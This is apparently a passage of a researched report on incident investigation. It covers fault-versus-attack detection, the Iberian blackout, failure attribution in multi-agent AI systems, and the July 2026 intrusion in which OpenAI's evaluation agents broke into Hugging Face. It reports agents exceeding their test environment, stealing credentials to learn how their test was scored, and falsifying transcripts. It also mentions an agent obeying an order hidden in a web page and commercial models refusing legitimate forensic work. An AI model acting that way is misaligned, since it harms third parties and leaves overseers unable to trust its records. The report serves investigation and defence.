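| | After the odd symptoms: accident / attack / model failure | After the old file cures the fault: accident / attack / model failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 42% / 56% / 2% | 91% / 7% / 3% |
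| Attacks four times as common | 16% / 83% / 1% | 75% / 22% / 2% |
| Model failures ten times as common | 35% / 46% / 19% | 72% / 5% / 22% |

Responders cannot know in advance which row applies, but they can check whether the choice of row would change what they do. In every row, an accident is the most likely cause after the cure, so it makes sense to restore service and look for an ordinary fault. In the conflict row, however, the chance of an attack is still 22%, which is far too high to stop looking for an intruder once service is restored.

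## How can investigators tell a fault from an attack in physical systems?

Water plants and power grids obey physical laws, so a program can calculate roughly what each sensor should read. For example, if water flows into a tank and none flows out, the level must rise. An anomaly detector raises an alarm when the readings break such a rule. But either a worn part or an intruder can produce those readings, so the alarm does not reveal the cause.

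### A slow valve in a test plant

Adepu and Mathur (2018), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest*, describe a detector for SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore that researchers use for experiments. One of its rules predicts the water level in a tank:

next level = current level + α × (inflow − outflow),

where α converts a flow into a change of level. The detector compares the prediction with the level sensor and raises an alarm if the average gap exceeds a threshold. Other rules link devices, so that an open inlet valve, for instance, must come with a flow in the pipe.

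If an attacker freezes the level reading at 790 mm while the tank drains, the controller keeps pumping until the pump runs dry, which may damage it. The tank rule can catch this because the flow meter shows water leaving the tank while the reported level stays constant.

Teams of invited hackers tested the detector in two competitions. It caught 10 of 18 attacks in 2016 and 21 of 31 in 2017. A second version, which read the plant's data archive, caught 24 of the 31 attacks in 2017. Many of the missed attacks, such as one that blanked an operator's screen, did not disturb the water. Others were too short to detect. When teams unplugged sensor cables for a few seconds, the controller kept using the last stored readings, and so did the detector. The absence of an alarm is therefore only weak evidence that there is no attack.

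The plant also had ordinary faults. One motorised valve sometimes took much longer to open than expected, which set off the alarm. Adepu and Mathur don't count this as a false alarm, since the process was abnormal. They write that their detectors do not show whether such behaviour has a natural cause or comes from a cyberattack. An attacker who delayed the command to the valve could produce the same readings.

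### Why the difference matters to a plant

In *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (industrial control systems), Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020) argued that researchers should treat distinguishing faults from attacks as a problem in its own right. They interviewed 19 researchers and plant engineers, 18 of whom had no method for doing this and knew of no reliable one.

According to the interviews, staff usually keep the process running after a fault and replace a part or switch to a spare line, but after an attack they may shut the plant for hours. If they mistake a fault for an attack, the plant can therefore lose a day's production, while the opposite mistake leaves the attacker in place. *Next Generation Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Barbeau, Carle and colleagues, 2019) points out that repairing equipment achieves nothing if an attacker is only making it appear faulty.

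Timing, one of several clues that Ahmed and colleagues suggested, seems unreliable. They expect faults to be sudden and brief and attacks to last longer, but bearings wear out over months, and Stuxnet changed the speed of Iran's centrifuges only for short periods.

Checking the direction of cause and effect is more promising. A broken inlet valve changes the reading of the flow meter behind it, but a broken flow meter leaves the valve and its reported position unchanged. An attacker who falsifies the meter's reading also has to falsify the valve's reported position, or the two will not match.

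They also proposed combining physical readings with network traffic. A false reading may look like a fault if investigators have only the plant's data, but the traffic may show that someone intercepted and changed it.

### Comparing three records of one measurement

*Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for software that manages solar panels, batteries and other small power sources. Each measurement leaves three records: the reading captured in the field, the network packet that carries it, and the log of the software that receives it. An analyst compares the three and checks the value against a history of normal readings.

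| Field reading and packet | Packet and log | Where suspicion falls |
|---|---|---|
| Differ | Agree | The communication link |
| Agree | Differ | The receiving software |
| Agree | Agree, with an unusual value | The physical process |

Even if the records match, an attacker may have corrupted the software's memory after the reading arrived. The method therefore maps how each number in the program depends on earlier ones. If a result does not follow from its inputs, the analyst suspects tampering inside the program.

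The next table gives the magnitude of one electrical measurement in three of the test cases.

| True cause | Field reading | Packet | Log | Analyst's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 1,972,301.79 | 1,972,301.79 | 1,972,301.79 | Fault |
| False data sent by an attacker | 1,156,739.53 | 1,430,307.59 | 1,430,307.59 | False data |
| Fault, followed by tampering | 1,972,301.79 | 1,896,739.42 | 1,896,739.42 | False data (wrong) |

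In the false-data case, the packet's value is 24% higher than the field reading. The log matches the packet, so the software recorded what it received, and the number must have changed on the way. In the fault case, the field reading, packet and log all show the same value, which is outside anything in the normal history, and the software's later calculations follow from it.

In the last case, a real fault occurred, and an attacker then changed the packet by about 4% to mislead the investigation. An analyst who blames the false data has correctly detected tampering on the link but mistaken it for the cause of the failure.

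An attacker who controls the sensor can produce the opposite error. Replacing the sensor's internal software, or holding a heat source against a temperature probe, makes the reading false before anything records it. The field reading, the packet and the log then agree, so the test wrongly indicates a fault. Ahsan and colleagues do not test this case, but it follows from the design, because all three records come from one sensor and their agreement shows only that nobody changed the number afterwards.

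Catching that attacker takes a separate instrument, and the physical rules of the Singapore plant help. According to Adepu and Mathur, an attacker who wanted to hide that one pump is running would have to falsify the level readings of two tanks and the reading of a flow meter, and then the readings of more sensors further along the process. Each extra sensor makes the deception harder, so the physical rules and the three records work best together.

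The evidence for the method is still thin, since Ahsan and colleagues invented the event records for their five cases and give no accuracy rate. A person still chooses which part of the program to examine and draws the final conclusion. The method also needs complete logs, which many plants don't keep. A mismatch between the packet and the reading does not prove intent, since a software bug that converts units wrongly would also cause one.

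### Expert judgement and the floodgate

In *Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures* (2021), Sabarathinam Chockalingam and colleagues also use evidence that data logs don't contain, such as how well a site is guarded. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. A program can use it to apply Bayes' rule to many clues together.

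The case studied is a floodgate whose sensor reports the wrong water level. The top layer of the network holds conditions that make one cause more likely, such as weak physical access control or poor maintenance. The middle layer holds the possible causes. The bottom layer holds observations and tests, such as whether the sensor works again after someone cleans it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the site is well guarded and poorly maintained, so the probability of an attack starts at 5%. A technician cleans the sensor, but its readings are still wrong. If that happens in 40% of technical failures and 95% of attacks, the probability of an attack rises to 11%. Then staff find that the sensor at the next gate went wrong at the same moment. If that happens in 5% of technical failures and 40% of attacks, the probability rises to 50%.

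Attacks on floodgates are too rare for such percentages to be calculated from past cases, so Chockalingam and colleagues ask safety and security experts to estimate them on a scale that pairs words with numbers. Eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 256 ways, too many to ask about, so the researchers use a simplified model in which an expert judges the effect of each condition separately.

The accuracy of the answer depends on these judgements. If the experts had put the chance of two simultaneous technical failures at 10% instead of 5%, the final probability of an attack would have been 33%. Experts reviewed the structure of the floodgate network, but the researchers did not test its probabilities against real incidents. The network may be most useful for showing an operator which test to do next.

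### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. A panel of 49 experts investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls the blackout the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

The voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Many generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb reactive power to lower the voltage.

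Voltage in Spain began to vary noticeably at about 10:30. In the half hour before the blackout, power on the grid oscillated, and the Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations with measures they had agreed in advance. These measures also reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage, though it was still within its limits. Staff had disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low and had to reconnect them by hand. At 12:32, only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use.

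The generators did not make up the difference. Renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, so a solar farm that halved its output also halved its absorption. Some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required. Spain also allows up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, so voltage could rise only a little further before generators disconnected to prevent damage.

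The times below come from ENTSO-E and Power Magazine.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

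Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose, causing more plants to disconnect. Automatic defences then cut off customers, but this could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. Cutting demand is the right response to a shortage of generation, but it also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

According to the panel's full report, the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds. The European scale for classifying incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so an investigator who relied on that scale would have found no violation before the collapse.

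### What the investigators could examine

The panel reconstructed these seconds from the records of power plants, large electricity users, and transmission and distribution companies (ENTSO-E, *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal*, 2025). Portugal and France supplied their data promptly. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the panel had serious difficulty getting good data from several Spanish distributors and generating companies.

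WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's statement that data were still missing when the investigation ended, especially on plants that disconnected before the blackout. These gaps matter because a plant's own records are the best evidence of whether a protective device or someone's command switched it off.

The search for a cyberattack began at once. *Spanish grid operator rules out cyberattack for causing blackout* (Clark and Weise, 2025) reported that on 29 April an executive of Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish grid, ruled out an intrusion at its control centre but called the conclusion preliminary. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez said the same day that the government had not yet excluded an attack, according to *Red Eléctrica rules out a cyberattack* (Ara, 2025). Both positions were reasonable, because an intruder could have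 entered through the companies that own the power plants, and Red Eléctrica could not check their computers.

A Spanish court also opened an inquiry into a possible cyberattack that day and asked for technical reports within ten days, according to FAU (2025), a German university's early analysis of the blackout.

On 30 April the Spanish government set up Comité 28-A, whose members included the military cyber command and the national cryptologic centre. The committee's slides, *Análisis de las circunstancias que concurrieron en el cero eléctrico*, describe its inquiry as the largest cybersecurity investigation ever carried out in Spain. More than 75 people in six teams examined 133 gigabytes of data and logs and inspected 14 companies on site. On 17 June the committee reported that it had found no evidence of a cyberattack.

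The logs covered 20 to 28 April, so they should include any command that an intruder sent on the day, but they might miss the original break-in. At Petro Rabigh, the Saudi refinery, the attackers were in the network for months.

Reversemode's *A new Cyber-Physical Angle in Spain’s Blackout* (2025), a blog post published the day after the committee's report, analysed telemetry from thousands of Spanish solar inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. An anonymous source supplied the data. The post examined how the inverters might be linked to the voltage oscillations, a question the committee was still investigating, according to the post. Many inverters acting together would not alone indicate an attack, because devices with the same settings respond alike to the same voltage.

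In October, ENTSO-E's chair, Damian Cortinas, said that nothing in the panel's findings pointed to a cyberattack (The Sun, *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*). The electrical evidence alone could not have settled this, because the voltage might have risen in much the same way if an intruder had ordered the Granada plants to disconnect. The case for an accident is strong because the grid's known weaknesses explain the cascade without an attacker and, separately, a large search of the companies' computers found no sign of one.

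### How long each finding took

| Finding | Date | Days after the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Red Eléctrica rules out an intrusion at its control centre | 29 April 2025 | 1 |
| The government committee reports | 17 June 2025 | 50 |
| Red Eléctrica publishes its own report | 18 June 2025 | 51 |
| ENTSO-E's panel publishes the sequence of events | 3 October 2025 | 158 |
| ENTSO-E's panel publishes the causes | 20 March 2026 | 326 |

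The preliminary statement about the control centre has held up, but the first description of the failure was incomplete. On 29 April, Red Eléctrica reported two disconnections within 1.5 seconds. The panel later identified three major disconnections over a period of 20 seconds and took almost eleven months to explain them.

Part of the delay came from the number of causes. Red Eléctrica (2025) blamed plants that disconnected when they should not have and others that broke the voltage rules. The company has an interest in this explanation because it decides which plants must run to keep the grid stable. Bialek (2026), in slides for a Cambridge energy seminar, notes that only ten conventional plants were providing dynamic voltage support, few of them in the south, where the cascade began.

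In a press release a year after the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2026) said the European panel had confirmed its conclusions. The panel did fault the generators, but it also listed the manual reactors and Spain's high voltage limit among the causes. It left liability to the national authorities.

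## How can investigators trace a failure through a group of AI agents?

Investigators of the Iberian blackout could check each company's account against the physics of the grid. A group of AI agents leaves mostly text as evidence, and investigators can't use physical laws to tell which message was wrong. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure, and they have tried to automate it since 2025.

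### Two definitions of the step that caused a failure

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined the task that most later work adopts in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Investigators use the record of a failed run to find the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, and the agent that took that step.

Let τ be the run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ(i, t) be an imagined version of the run in which agent i acts correctly at step t. Everything before step t stays the same, and the later steps adjust to the correction. The error is decisive if

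Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0.

If several errors qualify, the answer is the one with the smallest t.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the first step after which failure was inevitable. If τ₁…ₜ is the run up to step t, and c is a way it could have continued, that step is

t* = min{t : Z(τ₁…ₜ followed by c) = 1 for every possible c}.

The two definitions can pick out different steps. In this invented run, a client asks for a company's 2025 sales.

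| Step | Action | Would correcting it save the run? | Could the run still succeed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner requests the 2025 figure | Nothing to correct | Yes |
| 2 | The researcher reports the 2024 figure | Yes | Yes, if the checker notices |
| 3 | The writer puts that figure in the answer | Nothing to correct | Yes, if the checker notices |
| 4 | The checker approves the answer without opening the source | Yes | No |
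| 5 | The coordinator sends the answer | Nothing to correct | No |

Correcting either step 2 or step 4 would have saved the run, so Zhang and colleagues' definition selects the earlier of the two, the researcher's step 2. Chen and colleagues' definition selects the checker at step 4, because the group could still have caught the mistake until then. A developer would start with the researcher to reduce wrong figures, or with the checker to find out why the safeguard failed.

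If investigators applied the inevitability definition literally, they would rarely blame any agent for an error before the final steps, because some later agent might always notice it by luck. Chen and colleagues avoid this by counting a run as recoverable only while an agent whose role includes checking still has a chance to act.

### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed attempts by 127 systems to answer real-world questions. In 126 of the attempts, which last at most ten steps, a program assembled the team of agents. The other 58, which last up to 130 steps, come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which a coordinator directs agents that browse the web and read files. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the errors.

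The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the same errors. It was best at identifying the right agent when it saw the whole log at once (53.5% of cases), and best at identifying the right step when it saw the log one step at a time (14.2%). Guessing the step at random would be right about 12% of the time on average. On the longest logs, the model's accuracy fell to nearly zero.

Over many runs, the methods correctly identified the agent that failed most often. That helps a developer decide which agent to improve, but it is little use in a crisis, when only one run matters.

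### Results in 2026

Part of the difficulty was missing information, because the Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three systems, including Magentic-One, and recorded full inputs, settings and tool results. An AI agent that could search these records correctly identified the agent responsible in 65.9% of runs and the faulty step in 30.3%. When it had only the agents' outputs, the rates were 54% and 17%.

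In those tests the searching agent also knew the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, its accuracy on the full records fell to 59.1% in identifying the agent at fault and 26.1% in identifying the faulty step. Responders in a crisis may likewise see that something went wrong without knowing what the agents should have produced.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply a different method, CHIEF, to the Who&When logs in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*. CHIEF turns a log into a graph of subtasks, agents and steps, with arrows showing where each step got its information. A language model writes a test for each subtask, and CHIEF then works backwards from the failure through the subtasks that do not pass. If a suspect step received good input but produced a bad result, CHIEF places the error there. If the input was already bad, the search continues upstream.

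*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes EMFA, a method that also works backwards, then labels where an error enters, spreads, changes or gets corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat an action without making progress. Finally, a language model judges which of up to four candidate steps would have made the run succeed if corrected. Removing the search for loops reduced step accuracy on the short runs from 50% to 33%.

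The table shows accuracy on Who&When. The first two rows come from Liao and colleagues, and the CHIEF figures are Wang and colleagues' own. The last two rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic by giving them the logs with a plain prompt.

| Method | Short runs: agent / step | Long runs: agent / step |
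|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% / 19% | 12% / 4% |
| Baseline: a model reads the whole log | 60% / 16% | 48% / 5% |
| CHIEF | 77% / 52% | 78% / 29% |
| EMFA | 67% / 50% | 74% / 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, plain prompt | 65% / 52% | 68% / 36% |
| Opus 5, plain prompt | 67% / 51% | 82% / 36% |

EMFA's structure added a great deal to an old model, GPT-4o, but newer models reach about the same step accuracy without it. This comparison is rough. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test set of only 63 short and 28 long runs, so a single long run would shift the long-run result by almost four points. Newer models may also have seen Who&When in training, because it has been public since 2025. The CHIEF figures are uncertain too, since Liao and colleagues list it at 69% and 46% on the short runs.

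A graph of which agents used whose information is not enough on its own to tell an agent that introduced an error from one that inherited it. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. A later agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reaches the final answer. The paper's method checks at selected handovers whether the receiving agent used its source faithfully. On 1,228 failed runs from five datasets, it found the right step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than the same model did by reading the log alone.

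The highest scores for tracing failures come from tests on errors that researchers planted, and they are a poor guide to accuracy in a real incident. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that ranks steps by their words and character strings, using a simple statistical model trained on labelled failures. On 6,257 runs with planted errors, it found the right step 88.5% of the time, averaged over eight agent frameworks, compared with 77.1% for the best rival trained on the same data. On natural failures from Chen and colleagues' benchmark, it scored 27.1% and the rival scored 18.8%. Planted errors may have recognisable wording, which would help a method that relies on wording.

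### Probing the models that assign blame

Zheng and colleagues also investigated why models do badly at this task. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the failing step from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the log. With Qwen 7B, a small open model, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of the short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt.

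The researchers then looked inside the model for components whose attention tended to fall on the failing step, and for others that strongly influenced the answer. Feeding the step that the first group pointed to into the second group raised accuracy to 30.2% without retraining. They conclude that models contain information about failures that does not appear in their answers.

The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. The probe learned from labelled runs, while the prompted model got no such examples. Part of the probe's advantage may therefore come from learning patterns in the benchmark, such as the kinds of step that experts tend to blame. The researchers also used labelled runs to choose the components for the intervention. They probed only models with up to seven billion parameters, so the gap could be smaller in the much larger models that companies use.

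### Experts disagree about the right answer

All these scores measure agreement with human labels, which are uncertain. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 Who&When cases and judged the labels of 14 to be doubtful, including seven where it found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with the labels in 53% of the 15 clear cases but only 7% of the doubtful ones.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts were asked to mark every step that helped cause a failure in 289 runs. All three agreed on only 16% of the marked steps, and 56% were marked by only one expert. The paper argues that many failures have no single root cause, because experts differ on what the agents should have done. For example, one expert may expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt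 to solve the problem with code.

Some of this disagreement comes from the instructions, since experts who may mark any number of steps will differ more than experts who must choose one. Chen and colleagues asked for one step and one agent. Before discussing the cases, their experts' agreement was 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for agents, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is high enough to make the question meaningful, but an investigator who names one step with certainty is probably overconfident. Ranking steps by how many reviewers marked them, as In and colleagues do, gives a fairer picture of the evidence.

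### Testing a suspect by running it again

An investigator can test whether a step caused the failure by correcting it and running the system again. But language models can give different outputs for the same task, so the rerun may succeed by chance. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, studied 536 failures on web tasks. When they restarted a task from the beginning, the same failure recurred only 68% of the time, even with the model's randomness set to its minimum. Most of the other reruns failed in a different way.

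One method is to replay the recorded run. The system restarts, but each time an agent calls a model or a tool, the replay software returns the saved result instead of making a new call. If a request differs from the saved one, the replay stops. At the suspected step, the investigator applies a correction, and the system runs live from there. Replay without a correction reproduced the original failure 81% of the time. The rate is below 100% because the system still runs live from the suspected step onward.

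Correcting one suspicious step during a replay repaired 20% of the failures in a single attempt, while the best method that restarted the whole task repaired 7% in up to three attempts. Replay also gives better evidence, because everything before the correction stays the same.

Ma and colleagues use a similar test to check theories about a failure. If the run succeeds after the edit, the theory gains support. If the agents follow the corrected instruction and still fail, the theory is probably wrong. The test settled between 30% and 60% of the theories they tried, depending on the tasks. They also found that several edits could each repair the same run, so a successful edit shows one way to prevent the failure but does not prove it had only one cause.

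Replay is harder after a real incident because the outside world has changed. Someone may have edited the web page that an agent read, and a database it deleted may be impossible to restore. Investigators also need to run the replay in an isolated copy of the system, or the agent could repeat the damage.

### Causes outside the run

When the hospital's agent deleted the booking database, its decisive error under the definition was obeying the order hidden in a supplier's web page. This result leaves out the person who wrote the order.

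The published methods can attribute a failure only to participants in the run. *VerifyMAS* (2026) instructs the judging model to output only names from a given list of agents. Guo and colleagues' method has a label for adopting information without verifying it, which fits the hospital's agent well, but it assigns responsibility to whoever the log records as acting at the chosen step. To find out who wrote the page, investigators need evidence from outside the run, such as the page's edit history and the account that uploaded the text. Failure attribution can help show how an incident happened, but it cannot determine whether anyone intended the harm.

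A failure can also involve more than one error. Suppose two agents each supply a wrong figure, and either one would ruin the answer. Correcting only one still leaves a failed run, so neither error is decisive unless the imagined run also corrects the other. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) handle such cases by choosing the error whose correction would reduce the failure most. In the sales example, the failure needed both the researcher's mistake and the checker's, so choosing the earliest error hides the checker's part. Under the *VerifyMAS* rules, several agents can be responsible, but not an agent that only followed a faulty agent's instructions.

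Logs often include an agent's explanation of its own action. A language model generates this explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may not describe what led to the action. An agent that deleted a database might write that it was freeing storage space, even if storage had nothing to do with the deletion. Investigators should treat such an explanation as a lead and rely more on what the agent received and did.

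### Records to keep before a failure

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that investigators can still reach the wrong explanation when they have a complete record. With a poor record, they may have no way to tell the possible explanations apart. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, developers could not reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone. In their own benchmark, leaving out the agents' inputs cut accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30% to 19%.

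| Record | What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, settings and standing instructions | The provider updates the model under the same name, and a rerun tests a different one |
| Full inputs | All messages, documents and stored memories that the agent received | Nobody can tell whether the agent misread a good source or repeated a bad one |
| Tool results | Each call, with its arguments, result and status | An invented result looks like a retrieved one |
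| Identities | A separate account for each agent, and the person who authorised it | Ten agents that share an account look like one |
| Synchronised times | Times from a common clock, and a link from each message to the one it answers | A reply appears to come before the request |

Timestamps matter more in practice than in the benchmarks, which assume that only one agent acts at a time. Agents at two companies may act at once and keep separate logs. If the first company's clock is three seconds fast, a request its agent sends at 12:00:00 appears in its log at 12:00:03. The second company's agent replies one second later, and its log correctly shows 12:00:01. An investigator who merges the logs by time would then think the reply came before the request.

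So that a run can be replayed, Luan and colleagues also save the system's starting state and the order of events. Logs should be kept where the agents cannot edit them, because records were falsified in the Hugging Face intrusion. Full inputs can contain patient files or passwords, so an organisation that keeps them also has to restrict access and decide how long to store them.

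## How was the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 traced to OpenAI's agents?

Methods for tracing an error through a group of agents start from a run that somebody knows has failed. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, knew that AI agents had broken into its servers but not who was running them. OpenAI, which was running the agents and had their logs, did not know they had broken into another company. A week after the intrusion ended, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some stolen credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to a system), and the two companies discovered they were investigating the same event.

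### From the break-in to the admission

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in an isolated environment and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents in the test ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype, and the prototype drove most of the intrusion. The agents reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke in.

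| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | Earliest agent action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 16 or 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own network |
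| 20 July | The companies find that their two incidents are one |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. The company said it had informed law enforcement and did not know which model the agents used. It said the model could have been either a commercial one whose restrictions someone had bypassed or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run without restrictions.

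Both possibilities suggest a human attacker who had chosen a model and a target. That was a reasonable assumption, since Anthropic had reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its model for largely automated espionage. The disclosure noted that the agents seemed to be built on a security research tool, which was close to the truth, but it did not raise the possibility that a developer had lost control of its own test.

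OpenAI also started from the wrong assumption, and first contacted Hugging Face as a customer that might have lost data. Its technical report dates this contact to 17 July, while Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), based on a talk by OpenAI, gives 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff were investigating the alert in their own network and saw no link to Hugging Face.

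Reuters reported that OpenAI often runs several tests at once, which produce so much data that employees struggle to keep up. Seetharaman, Satter and Cai, also writing for Reuters, reported that OpenAI did not notice its agents' behaviour until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI. OpenAI said Reuters' earlier reporting contained inaccuracies but did not specify them.

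### What each company could see

| | Hugging Face, before 20 July | OpenAI, before 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| That someone had broken into Hugging Face | Yes | Only from the public disclosure |
| What the intruder did on Hugging Face's servers | Much of it | In its logs, but not yet recognised |
| Who was running the agents | No | Yes |
| What task the agents had received | No | Yes |

On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the network name of an OpenAI server.

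The matching credentials were not conclusive on their own, because some of the Hugging Face credentials that the agents used were already exposed on the internet and someone else could have had them too. OpenAI wrote that this match made it "possible" that the incidents were the same, and that the other two matches strengthened the connection.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the additional matches contribute. Suppose the investigators started with a 10% probability that the two events were part of the same incident. If credentials would match in 90% of cases where the events are part of the same incident and 5% of cases where they are separate, finding a match raises the probability to 67%. If the account and the server name would both match in 80% of same-incident cases but only 0.2% of separate ones, finding those matches too raises it from 67% to 99.9%.

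Hugging Face could not have reached the same conclusion from the server name alone. Intruders often route their traffic through machines they have taken over, so OpenAI could have been another victim. The agents did this with a server run by a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company. The match was convincing because OpenAI could connect the stolen files to a specific test in its own logs.

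Those logs also showed whether a person had chosen the target beforehand, which an investigator could not tell from the thousands of automated commands in Hugging Face's records. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, OpenAI supplied the part of the story that Hugging Face couldn't.

OpenAI had an interest in showing that nobody had ordered the attack, so outside confirmation was valuable. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period and questions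 that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

### AI tools in the forensic work

Hugging Face's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, published on 27 July, reconstructs about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups. Most achieved nothing, and the few that mattered were hidden among the rest. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the server the agents had used as a base, and matched them with records from its own platform.

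Reconstructing that many actions by hand was impractical, so the company had AI agents build the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoy activity. It estimated that this took hours instead of days.

The company first tried commercial models, which refused much of the work because the evidence consisted of real attack commands and the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

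Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials outside its network. Hugging Face advised other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it, but said it was not arguing against safety filters. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. That would solve the problem only for organisations approved before an incident.

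AI analysis also introduces errors. METR had to delegate much of its reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and the work took roughly $400,000 worth of model use. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so the transcripts alone are not conclusive evidence.

The reports disagree about what the agents wanted. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, which fitted the files they copied. METR, which could read the agents' messages, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports METR's conclusion, since most of the agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed it would not be enough. Hugging Face also wrote of "the agent", while METR counted about 700 that took part in the attack.

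### Corrections about other companies

It took longer to establish who else was involved. On 28 July, Modal confirmed that the agents had used its customer's server but said its own platform was not compromised. Forlini reports that Hugging Face "quietly" edited its timeline the next day to make this clear.

That same day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited an unnamed source who tied the server to CyberGym, which it described as the project behind the ExploitGym test. This could have suggested that the test's makers had left the server exposed. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face corrected this impression on 30 July, saying that the makers of ExploitGym had no part in OpenAI's test and that an unknown third party had set up the server and labelled it CyberGym. The label was weak evidence of ownership because anyone can install published software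 and keep its name.

Hugging Face also changed its description of the stolen files. It first wrote that the only customer content accessed was a set of test solutions in five datasets. The corrected version, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes five datasets whose names and files "suggest a connection" to the tests. Dubach argues that such changes are normal in an investigation as long as the company dates and explains them.

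### An intrusion that nobody ordered

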